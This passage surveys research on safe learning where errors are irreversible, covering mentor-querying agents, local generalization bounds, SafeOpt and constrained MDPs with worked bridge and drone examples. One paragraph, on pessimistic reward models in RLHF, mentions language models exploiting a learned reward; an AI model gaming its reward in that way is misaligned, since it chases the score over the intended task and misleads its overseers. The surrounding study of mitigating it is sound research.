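Cohen and his co-authors could not test the pessimistic imitator as a repair because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. The 2025 conference version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* still presents it as a theoretical alternative. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the top set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since the group might leave out the one model that matters. They also expect any such limit to lower the best performance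 an agent can reach.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical rule for such a group. In its most cautious form, the program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that output, divided by the average probability across the models. If the program applies this rule once to the three driving models, it brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.2, never accelerates and abstains with probability 0.3, as the imitator does. Trying again after a rejection makes abstention rarer but increases the risk.

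If some failures are acceptable, an agent can also check a small group of policies instead of every surviving hypothesis, as Kosoy's does. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an imitator that has a mentor's recorded actions from one environment and must act in another. In the second environment, it has seen only the states the mentor passed through. The imitator compares its policy with a few others that fit the recorded actions, called validators, and stops as soon as one of them disagrees. If a rival policy and 100 validators all come from the same distribution, the chance that the rival is the first to disagree is at most 1 in 101, by symmetry. The paper uses this to show that the number of validators needn't grow with the number of policies or the length of the run. The agent has no mentor to ask, and its regret counts only losses before it stops, so the guarantee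 suits a car that can pull over but not an aircraft in flight.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar guarantee without modelling the mentors. It treats any action that no mentor would take as the event to avoid. This requires short programs that describe the mentors' policies, which is more plausible when the mentors are programs than when they are people.

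*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward pessimistic instead of the imitator. In its experiments, language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on a pessimistic reward did better without the penalty. This suggests that a pessimistic reward reduces the usual kind of reward exploitation, but the result does not bound permanent errors.

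## Asking when no similar situation has been seen

An agent on the regularity-based route compares its current state with the states in which it has already asked the mentor, and asks again if none of the relevant ones is close enough. It has no list of world-models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent can be nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (final version 2026), Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Both proofs assume local generalization and a mentor whose policy comes from a class that an ordinary learner could learn if errors were harmless.

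### Which policies are simple enough

Two standard numbers measure how hard it is to learn a class of policies with two actions.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of actions. For example, a program that controls a bridge gate should let a lorry cross only if its weight is within some limit. Any one lorry is allowed under some limits and not under others, but no limit stops the lighter of two lorries and lets the heavier one cross, so the VC dimension of weight limits is 1.

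The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors that an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing the states one at a time. The opponent also chooses the right answers, but at least one policy in the class must fit them all. If the limit is one of 1,000 values, the opponent can force nine errors by repeatedly sending a lorry that splits the remaining values in half and declaring the learner's prediction wrong. If the limit can be any number, the opponent can keep halving forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is still 1.

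An opponent who does this has to choose weights ever more precisely, which smooth inputs prevent. States are σ-smooth if the probability of any set of states is never more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.01 and a uniform baseline, the next lorry's weight has at most a 10% chance of falling in any given thousandth of the range. Ten halvings shrink the range that still matters to about a thousandth of its original size, so the opponent can then hit it at most about one time in ten.

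The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues holds if the mentor's class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has a finite VC dimension and the states are σ-smooth for some σ above zero. Ordinary online learning is possible under the same conditions. It is an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough when an opponent fully controls the states. With more than two actions, the agent can run a separate yes-or-no learner for each action, which multiplies the bounds on risk and queries by the number of actions.

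### How the agent decides whether to ask

In the later paper by Plaut and colleagues, the agent does the following at each step.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on some of the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. Among its stored answers, the agent looks for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is more than ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
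4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.
5. In either case, with probability k/T, it uses the step for training. It asks the mentor if it has not already done so, and passes the answer to the learning algorithm.

Suppose that ε is 100 kg at the bridge, and that the mentor, an engineer, has let a 30-tonne lorry cross and turned away a 45-tonne one. A 30.05-tonne lorry arrives, and the learning algorithm proposes letting it cross. The engineer allowed a lorry only 50 kg lighter, so the agent opens the gate. The algorithm then proposes letting a 44.95-tonne lorry cross. The nearest stored answer is also only 50 kg away, but the engineer turned that lorry away, so the answer is not evidence that crossing is safe. The nearest lorry that the engineer let cross was almost 15 tonnes lighter, so the agent asks the engineer.

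The agent keeps training answers apart from stored ones because training answers come from a random sample of steps, which the proof can use to estimate the total number of errors. Stored answers come from unfamiliar states, which are not a fair sample of the states the agent meets. In a familiar state, the agent takes the proposed action even if the training answer then shows that it was wrong.

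Plaut and colleagues use a weighted vote as an example of a learning algorithm. It keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and it proposes each action with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that choose it. After each training answer, it multiplies the weight of every policy that was wrong by 1/e, about 0.37, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

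### Few errors, each with a small risk

The learning algorithm caps the number of errors, and the distance check caps the harm from each. Suppose a million lorries arrive, weighing up to 100 tonnes, and the limit is one of 1,000 values. Distances are scaled so that 100 tonnes counts as 1, and L is 1 on that scale. The agent trains on a random tenth of the lorries and uses an ε of 10 kg.

1. A good learning algorithm that saw the engineer's answer for every lorry would make at most nine errors.
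2. This one sees about a tenth of the answers, so it learns from only about one in ten of its errors. On average it proposes the wrong action at most 90 times.
3. Some of these proposals fail the distance check, and the agent asks. In the other cases, the engineer has chosen the same action for a lorry within 10 kg, which is a distance of 0.0001. By local generalization, the error adds at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe.
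4. The errors together add at most 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009.

The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore less than one percentage point below the engineer's. In general, if R bounds the expected number of wrong proposals, the agent's regret is at most

L · ε · R

About 100,000 queries come from the random sample, and at most 90 come from unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong. The rest come from unfamiliar states where the proposal was right. Any two of these with the same answer must be more than 10 kg apart, since otherwise the later lorry would have been familiar. Only about 10,000 such weights fit between 0 and 100 tonnes. In total, the agent asks for an answer on roughly 11% of the lorries.

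The proof has to count the algorithm's wrong proposals separately, because they can lead the agent to store states that are close together. Suppose the engineer has let a 30-tonne lorry cross, and the algorithm proposes turning away the next one, which is 1 kg heavier. If the agent has no record of the engineer turning away a lorry of similar weight, it asks. If the engineer lets this lorry cross too, the proposal was wrong, and the agent has stored two states only 1 kg apart. This can happen only as often as the algorithm is wrong.

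A longer run can lower both the risk and the query rate. With a billion lorries, the agent could train on 2% of them and use an ε of half a kilogram. It would make at most 450 wrong proposals, adding a total risk of at most about 0.2%, and would ask for help with roughly 2% of the lorries.

In the hidden-bits world, the distance check works as well as it does here, but the number of errors grows in proportion to T. The VC dimension there equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit as T grows. In the hidden-interval world, there are few errors, but even one is fatal.

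If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's total risk can only rise during a run. An agent that behaves the same way whatever T is can therefore have a total that goes to zero only if it never takes any risk. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard device removes the need to know T in advance, but for this reason it cannot work for subconstant regret. With this device, the agent starts with a short horizon and, each time it runs out, begins again with one twice as long.

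### When an opponent chooses every state

If the weight limit can be any number, an opponent who picks the lorries can force an ordinary learner into an error every time. But these errors happen closer and closer to the limit, where local generalization makes them almost harmless. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that exploits this for states described by a single number.

The agent divides the range into intervals of length 1/g. It asks once in each interval it enters and reuses the answer there. After it has used an interval T/g times, it splits the interval in two and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. Only an interval that contains the limit can produce errors. There can be at most T/g errors at each interval length, and the lengths halve each time, so the total risk is at most

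L · (T/g) · (1/g + 1/(2g) + 1/(4g) + …) = 2LT/g²

If the mentor's policy consists of at most K stretches with one action each, the published bound on the added risk is 2LKT/g², and the agent makes at most (D + 4)g queries, where D is the distance between the two most extreme states. Both formulas include all constants. A policy with a single limit has K = 2. In that case, with L and D equal to 1, a million steps and g = 20,000, the added risk is at most 1% and the agent asks at most 100,000 times.

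### Risk and queries in many dimensions

A weight is a single number. If a state takes several numbers to describe, the agent needs far more stored answers to cover the space. A line of length 1 has room for at most about 100 states that are more than 0.01 apart. A square with sides of length 1 has room for about 10,000, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has room for about 10^20.

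Plaut and colleagues balance the two kinds of query by choosing k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms,

- the catastrophe regret is T^(−1/(2n+2));
- the number of queries is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Dividing the number of queries by T gives the regret again, so by these bounds, an agent with a 3% risk also asks on 3% of its steps. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms.

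| Numbers describing a state (n) | ε at T = 1,000,000 | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Queries at T = 1,000,000 | T at which regret reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 320,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 530,000 | 10^44 |

The missing factors weaken the guarantees further. When the guarantee relies on the VC dimension d, the regret bound contains a factor of about d log T + 1/σ. With d = 1 and σ = 0.1, this raises the figure of 0.03 in the top row to more than 0.6. The constant for covering the space grows quickly with the number of dimensions, n. With ten dimensions, two actions and states no more than 1 apart, the proof's limit on queries in unfamiliar states is below T, and therefore informative, only in runs of more than about 10^37 steps.

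The 2025 conference version of the earlier paper has different rates because it uses a different learning algorithm and balances regret against queries differently. In that version, Plaut and colleagues proved that regret is about T^(−1/(2n+1)) with about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. For a million steps, that gives a regret of 0.01 with 100,000 queries when n = 1, and 0.52 with 720,000 queries when n = 10.

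Danger is not to blame for these slow rates, since Ortner and Ryabko's bound for recoverable worlds grows just as fast.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The earlier paper left open whether an agent in an environment with traps and no resets can keep both its regret in reward and its number of queries sublinear. Plaut and colleagues showed in the later paper that it can, using a chain of three reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm that solves one problem into a solution to another.

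1. **Fewer answers.** Take any learner that makes few errors when it sees every answer. If it trains on a random sample of about k steps out of T, its error bound grows by a factor of at most about T/k. This is the factor of ten in the bridge example.
2. **Harmless errors.** Adding the distance check turns a learner that makes few errors into an agent that causes few catastrophes.
3. **Reward.** Any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change.

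The last of these is the surprising one, since an agent can be safe and useless. The proof starts by splitting the regret. Let M be the mentor's expected total reward in a run of its own and A the agent's in its run. Let N be what the mentor's actions would earn, one step at a time, in the states that the agent visits. Then

M − A = (M − N) + (N − A)

The state-based regret, M − N, measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's. The action-based regret, N − A, measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to Hell loses T − 1, and all of this regret is state-based. It has no action-based regret because the fatal action earns the same immediate reward as the right one and all actions in Hell are equally bad.

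The action-based regret is easy to bound. A single step earns at most 1, so this part can't exceed the number of errors.

For the state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues assume that local generalization also holds for the states that actions lead to. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a state at distance δ, the probability of landing in any given set of states changes by at most Lδ.

1. At each step, take the set of states for which the mentor's chance of being there exceeds the agent's by the most, and call this difference the gap. Both start in the same way, so the gap is zero at first.
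2. The gap can widen only when the agent's action leads somewhere different from where the mentor's action would have led from the same state.
3. For any set of states X, the probability that an action leads into X is a number between 0 and 1 that satisfies local generalization. The catastrophe guarantee uses no other property of μ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it holds for this probability too.
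4. The total widening is therefore at most the bound on catastrophe regret. If that bound is 0.03, the gap never exceeds 0.03, and being in worse states costs the agent at most 0.03 of reward per step.

The argument works because the agent never observes μ. It behaves the same whatever μ stands for, so the same run satisfies the bound for every possible μ. An agent that waits forever would pass if μ could only be the chance of staying out of Hell, but μ can also be the chance of being in Heaven at the next step. In that case, a mentor who goes to Heaven scores 1 and the waiting agent scores 0.

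The regret in reward is about T times the catastrophe regret, or T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For T = 1,000,000, this is about 32,000 out of a possible million when n = 1, and 530,000 when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues believe they may be the first to prove that an agent can earn nearly as much as its mentor, while needing less and less help, in an unknown world of unlimited size that never resets and where errors can be permanent.

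In this setting, the smoothness that the VC version of the theorem needs must come from the environment. If every action led to one definite state, smoothness would allow at most 1/σ different destination states. In a deterministic environment with more than that, the designers must instead use classes with a finite Littlestone dimension.

The agent also learns only what the mentor would do and never uses the rewards it receives. Kosoy's agent can do better than the mentor, but nothing in the proof shows that this one can.

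### The case for local generalization

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization partly on the grounds that carrying knowledge over to similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence, and they cite research on how people learn. They also derive it from a more familiar assumption. Suppose that the risk of each action changes by at most L times the distance between states, and that the mentor always takes the safest action. Then copying the mentor's action from a state at distance δ does harm of at most 2Lδ:

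1. The copied action is less safe here than in the other state by at most Lδ.
2. In the other state, it was at least as safe as the action that the mentor would take here.
3. That action is safer here than in the other state by at most Lδ.

The derivation fails if the mentor is sometimes careless, because the mentor may then give a safe answer in one state and a risky answer in a neighbouring one. Copying the risky answer can do great harm.

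A common objection is that a tiny difference can separate safety from disaster. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding of the situation would place the two cases far apart, as with the spots on an X-ray. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding, as long as it is given the distance to the nearest relevant stored state.

Every environment has some encoding that satisfies local generalization, but that encoding may not be useful. Designers could place all states at least 1/L apart, and the inequality would then allow any amount of harm. But with a small ε, the agent would treat every new state as unfamiliar and have to ask the mentor each time. A useful encoding must use few dimensions and place states far apart when the differences between them are dangerous and close together when those differences are harmless. Designers would already need to know a good deal about what is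 dangerous to build one.

The distances also have to be almost free of error. In the bridge example, the agent may make up to 90 errors, and the total risk stays below 1% only because each adds at most 0.0001. If the distance check wrongly passed a state as familiar, an error there could be fatal. To keep such failures from adding more than another 0.009 to the risk, the check could fail on no more than about one in 10,000 of the steps where the agent's proposal is wrong. The check may well be least reliable on these steps, where it is most needed. In a research agenda on generalization and caution, Plaut observes that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in image classification, but have studied it less for agents, where the safety risks are greatest.

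### Known policies, hidden facts and initial data

The agent must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This requirement replaces the prior-based approach's requirement that the true hypothesis be on the list. If the class contains only policies close to the mentor's, the usual theorems allow about √T errors over T steps, even when the learner sees every answer. For a million steps, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14. Plaut and colleagues say that √T bounds are too weak for their result on reward.

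The class must also be small enough to compute with. Over T steps, the weighted vote may need a list of up to (41T)^d policies to approximate a class of VC dimension d. For a million steps, that is 41 million policies when d = 1 and about 1.7 quadrillion when d = 2. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason, but suggest that known techniques might avoid writing out the list.

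The agent must observe everything that matters about its state. Suppose a driving instructor can feel ice under the tyres but the car's sensors can't detect it. An icy road and a wet one may then look identical to the car, so the distance between them is zero. Local generalization would require the instructor's answer for the wet road to be exactly as safe on the ice. A distance of zero would not prompt the car to ask for help, however small its ε.

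Plaut and colleagues propose addressing the slow rates in many dimensions by giving the agent an initial set of recorded data, so that it need not cover the whole space with queries. They expect this to improve the bounds significantly but have not proved it. Records of the mentor's past decisions would make many states familiar from the start, and collecting them might take far less effort than interrupting someone during the run. But covering ten dimensions evenly at a spacing of 0.1 takes about 10^10 records, so the approach is most promising if the agent's situations fill only a small part of the space, as those in ordinary driving probably do. It helps least with rare situations that nobody has recorded, where the agent would still have to ask.

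### Trial runs instead of advice

A mentor can also help by showing what would happen. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues study a learner that can request rollouts, which are trial runs of a policy it chooses. For a large class of environments with traps, they prove that regret over T steps is of order √T with only about log T steps of rollouts. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give regret of 1,000 and require 14 steps of rollouts, compared with 32,000 for both regret and queries in the one-dimensional case above. In small grid worlds, their algorithm also did better than two standard algorithms designed for environments where errors are recoverable.

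These rates depend on conditions that the distance-based agent doesn't need. The number of states must be finite, and the regret bound grows in proportion to it. The bound also contains a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, this quantity makes both the regret and the number of rollouts grow linearly with T.

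Unlike a rollout, a mentor's advice doesn't require anyone to try the action. An engineer who knows a bridge's weight limit can say whether a lorry should cross. A rollout would require sending the lorry over to see whether the bridge holds, which is acceptable only in a simulator or on a bridge whose loss would not matter.

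## What can take the mentor's place

Some guarantees don't need anyone to answer questions during the run. The designers give the agent safety information before it starts, such as an action that is harmless everywhere, a few settings they know are safe, or a policy that stays within the limits. Each guarantee is only as reliable as that information.

### An action that is always safe

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that, at each step, sees an input described by n numbers and then either abstains or commits. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing means following a task policy that the agent learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes only the reward of the action it takes, with some noise, so when it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

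The agent also has two pieces of information about committing. Committing earns more than 0 at one reference point, which stands for the situations the task policy already handles well. The reward for committing also differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. Committing therefore can't lose more than L·d at a distance d from the reference point.

The agent always abstains outside a trusted region, which is a ball around the reference point. Its radius is ln T, the natural logarithm of the horizon T, which is about 13.8 for a million steps and 20.7 for a billion.

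1. It divides the ball into bins with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). For a million steps and inputs described by one number, this gives about 2,800 intervals of length 0.01.
2. When an input falls in a bin, the agent works out the highest average reward that committing there could plausibly have. This is the average it has observed so far, plus a margin for noise and another for variation within the bin.
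3. If even this figure is below zero, it abstains in that bin from then on. Otherwise it commits and records the reward.

So the agent learns by trial and error, even in bins where committing is harmful. It stops committing quickly where the harm is large, because the number of trials it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the average loss. With L = 1 and a million steps, no single trial can lose more than about 14, which is small compared with the million the agent might gain.

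The radius comes from a formula, not from experience, so the agent has no evidence that committing is good throughout the region it trusts. The formula only limits how bad one trial can be, and because ln T grows very slowly, this limit stays tiny compared with T. But ln T also grows without bound, so for any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the region goes to zero.

Regret here compares the agent with someone who takes the better action at every step. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

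(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T)

where σ measures the noise and ν̄(ln T) is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers the opportunities that the agent misses outside it. Both are sublinear, but the bound is slow to become useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T. If L + σ² and the hidden constant are both 1, the first term alone drops below T only after about 25 million steps for n = 1, and after about 10^20 for n = 2.

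The agent did much better than this in simulations of up to 500,000 steps, where each input was a single number, x. Committing always earned 1 in half of the tests and 1 − |x| in the other half, where the agent should commit only within a distance of 1 from the reference point. The inputs came either from a normal distribution or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values. Liaw and Plaut's agent did well in all four combinations. A standard learner that explores without regard to distance did well in three, but lost enormous amounts when the inputs were Cauchy and the reward fell with distance. Liaw and Plaut offer these simulations as illustrations, not as a rigorous test.

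### Where caution is necessary and where it fails

Liaw and Plaut also prove two limits. The first is that an agent that commits at the first step whatever the input, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the reference point, and the average distance is infinite. The regret at the first step is then at least L‖x‖ − 1, which has an infinite average.

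Every loss in this example is finite, but the expected loss is infinite. With Cauchy inputs, the chance that an input is farther away than some large distance d is about 0.64/d, so the chance that it is between d and 2d away is about 0.32/d. Each input in that range causes a loss of at least about L·d, so together they add at least about 0.32L to the expected loss. Inputs between 2d and 4d away add at least as much again, as does each further doubling of the distance. An agent that first waits for a fixed number of steps has the same problem.

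The second limit applies to every algorithm. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the reference point. Committing always earns 1 in a good world, but in a bad world it earns 1 − L‖x‖, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. Both worlds are consistent with everything the agent knows.

1. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, the two worlds look alike until the agent commits, so the probability p that it ever commits is the same in both.
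2. In the good world, an agent that never commits loses T, so the expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.
3. In the bad world, committing once costs LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least p(LT − 1).
4. With L = 1, these two numbers add up to at least T − 1. In one of the worlds, the expected regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, or about half a million for a million steps. Other values of L change the numbers but not the linear growth.

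This does not contradict the sublinear bound, which is for a fixed distribution, because the inputs here move farther away as T grows. Abstaining also keeps the agent safe in both worlds, but the agent never learns whether it could have been useful.

Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length T. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 500 steps, but a long enough run can make up for it, whereas no run can make up for a fatal crash. Designers could represent a crash by a very large loss, but L would then have to be large too. If committing at a distance of 5 could lose a million, L would have to be at least 200,000. Over a million steps, the agent would still try committing anywhere within a distance of 13.8, where a single trial could lose up to about 2.8 million. The guarantee therefore suits harms that build up gradually as situations become less familiar,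 but offers little protection against a trap close to the reference point.

### Expanding a region from a safe start

Liaw and Plaut suggest that an agent could extend its trusted region around bins where committing has gone well. An older algorithm, SafeOpt, already uses evidence to expand its region in this way. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues designed it for problems such as choosing settings for a medical device (*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2015). Each setting x has an unknown score f(x), and the algorithm must never test a setting whose score is below a threshold h.

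The designers supply a starting set of safe settings, a constant L that limits how fast the score can change, and a Gaussian process, which is a prior over smooth functions. From this prior and the noisy results so far, SafeOpt calculates a lower and an upper confidence bound on every score. If ℓ(x) is the lower bound for a setting x that it has already certified as safe, it also certifies every setting x′ for which

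ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two. SafeOpt tests only certified settings. It considers those that might have the best score and those whose results might certify new settings, and picks the one whose score is most uncertain.

Suppose an engineer tunes one parameter of a drone's controller on a scale from 0 to 10. The safety score must not fall below 0, L is 1, and the engineer knows that a setting of 2 is safe. The algorithm is not given the true score, which is 3.2 − 0.5x for settings up to 7. The score is therefore negative just above 6.4, but becomes positive again above 8. Testing a setting repeatedly brings the lower bound on its score to within 0.1 of the true value. The table shows how the upper edge of the safe region moves.

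| Setting tested | True score | Lower bound | Safe region now extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 4.1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 5.15 |
| 5.15 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 5.675 |
| 5.675 | 0.3625 | 0.2625 | 5.9375 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 6.2, where the lower bound is 0 and the expansion stops. Settings between 6.2 and 6.4 are safe, but the algorithm can't certify them without more precise measurements. Even with perfect measurements, it can't reach the settings above 8, because the unsafe stretch is too wide. It would need a lower bound of 1.8 at 6.2 to certify 8 from there.

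Sui and colleagues show that this limit applies to any algorithm with the same information, so they compare SafeOpt with the best reachable setting rather than the best one overall. The designers choose a probability δ. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and comes within ε of the best reachable score after a finite number of tests. In an experiment with recorded data on electrical stimulation of injured rats' spinal cords, SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable region and very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose one.

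Later versions also require a safe starting point. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the method to flying robots, beginning with parameters that are already safe. The algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) expands the safe region as far as it can before searching it for the best setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more kinds of measurement noise but still assumes at least one safe starting point.

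In these problems, testing a setting doesn't change which settings are available next. Sui and colleagues chose this restriction because it allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees. It fits a moving vehicle less well than a device that returns to the same condition after every test.

### When the prior is wrong

SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on its prior, so a poor prior can lead it to certify dangerous settings. The theory gives a formula for the width of the bounds, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead. The formula needs an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions with bigger or sharper swings. They ran SafeOpt on one simulated function in three ways, 10,000 times each.

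| How SafeOpt set its confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (two standard deviations) | 2,862 |
| Formula, with a norm that was too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

The two runs with the formula used a δ of 1%, which would allow about 100 unsafe runs. The theorem was correct, but it offered no protection once the norm was wrong. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, argues that nobody can currently derive a reliable limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Setting a very high limit as a precaution may leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

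The 2024 paper proposes a version that doesn't use the prior for safety. If a test at x gives a reading of y, and readings are never wrong by more than E, the algorithm certifies x′ when

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true score at x is at least y − E, and the score at x′ can be lower than that by at most L times the distance. If L and E are right, the algorithm will never run an unsafe test. Engineers may be able to get L from physics or from detailed simulations. They can't get it by experimenting on the real system, because those experiments would already have to be safe. An error in L is dangerous. If the true L in the drone example were 3, the score at 4.1 could be as low as −4.2, yet the algorithm would certify that setting after testing the drone at 2.

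A prior can also favour the safe action directly. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a Bayesian agent takes action a if, under its prior, that action probably leads to Heaven. If the prior is misleading, the agent is in Hell before it sees any evidence against the prior. The agent also has to be more reliable the more dangerous choices it faces, because small risks add up. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 separate choices, it would have to be right about 99.999% of the time.

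Such confidence might come from physics, accident records or recordings of what careful people did. With recordings, a mentor has still supplied the information, but before the run. The mathematics provides no way to check whether the confidence is justified.

### A safe policy with room to spare

Another line of work starts with a complete policy that is safe but possibly not very good. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study an agent that runs in episodes of H steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost of every episode must stay within a limit. The agent knows one policy whose expected total cost is below the limit, and it knows that cost. The difference between that cost and the limit is the slack, which gives the agent room to experiment.

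At first the agent repeats the safe policy and collects data. Once its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the known cost and the limit, it starts picking the policy that might earn the most among those whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit. The regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K divided by the slack between the known cost and the limit, and with high probability no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit.

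Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let the agent experiment from the first episode. At the start of each episode, the agent runs the safe policy with probability λ and an untested policy otherwise. In the first episode, it assumes that the untested policy might have the highest possible cost, H. If the limit is α and the safe policy costs β, it sets

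λ = (H − α)/(H − β)

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost limit is 10 and the safe policy has a cost of 4. Then λ is 90/96, or 93.75%, and the agent runs the untested policy one time in 16. Even if that policy has a cost of 100, the average is 0.9375 × 4 + 0.0625 × 100 = 10, equal to the limit. If the safe policy had a cost of 9.9, the agent could try the untested one only about once in 900 episodes. The agent can experiment more often as it gathers evidence about costs.

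When the known policy has little slack, an agent can reduce its regret by first looking for a safer starting policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, designed an agent that stays within the limit while searching. Suppose the known policy has a slack of 0.1 and the safest possible policy has a slack of 5. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, the search cuts regret over a million episodes from about 10,000 to about 202. They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve how regret depends on the two slacks.

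Readers can easily misunderstand "zero constraint violation" in this literature. In the example with a limit of 10, if each unit of cost were an injury, the first episode could have one chance in 16 of causing 100 injuries and still satisfy the constraint. Stradi and colleagues don't let safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones, but their guarantee still averages over the possible outcomes within each episode.

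The designers can't solve this by setting the limit to zero, because costs are never negative, so no policy would have any slack and the method could not start. Each episode also begins with a reset, so no damage carries over to the next.

The agent also needs to know a specific safe policy. If it knows only that one exists, the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Stradi and colleagues can limit the total violation during learning but can't prevent it.

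### Whether a mentor is needed

To have a safety guarantee in a world with traps, an agent needs safety information that it did not get by trial and error. A person who answers questions during the run is one source, but the agent can have a guarantee without such a mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues sort researchers' assumptions into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help. They put the work on known safe policies in the second group.

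Prior knowledge and outside help differ partly in when the information arrives. Somebody has to choose SafeOpt's starting set, often an expert who could also have answered questions later. But information given in advance has to cover every situation in which the agent might rely on it. A constant L must hold across the whole region the agent explores, and a safe default must be safe wherever the agent uses it. A mentor only has to know about the states in which the agent asks for help.

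A mentor can also help an agent safely reach places it could never safely reach by itself. In the drone example, an engineer who had already flown the drone at a setting of 9 could tell the algorithm that this setting was safe. If the score there were 1, one round of tests would certify every setting from 8.1 to 9.9, which no amount of testing that began at 2 could do.

However, Liaw and Plaut point out that even an agent that will eventually get help may have to keep itself safe until help arrives. A safe default gives the agent something to do while it waits.

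### Where a safe default exists

Stradi and colleagues consider it common in practice to have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. This is plausible for many systems. A program that bids for advertising space spends nothing if it makes no bids, a nerve stimulator can stay switched off, and a drone on the ground can remain there. In these cases, doing nothing forgoes only the benefit the agent would have provided, as in the model of Liaw and Plaut.

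The assumption fails when harm will follow unless somebody acts. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may leave the patient bleeding. A car at speed has no equivalent of staying switched off, because leaving the steering and pedals as they are is also a choice, and is often fatal. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and it can stop safely only if the road ahead stays clear and the drivers behind react in time.

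The default for a car is therefore a whole manoeuvre, such as slowing down and pulling over, and it works only from some states. To keep it available, the car must avoid following too closely or entering a narrow tunnel too fast. Liaw and Plaut's model can't represent this need to plan ahead, because the agent's actions in it don't affect which inputs come next. Moldovan and Abbeel addressed it by restricting an agent to policies from which it can recover with high probability. Sui and colleagues note that such policies don't always exist.

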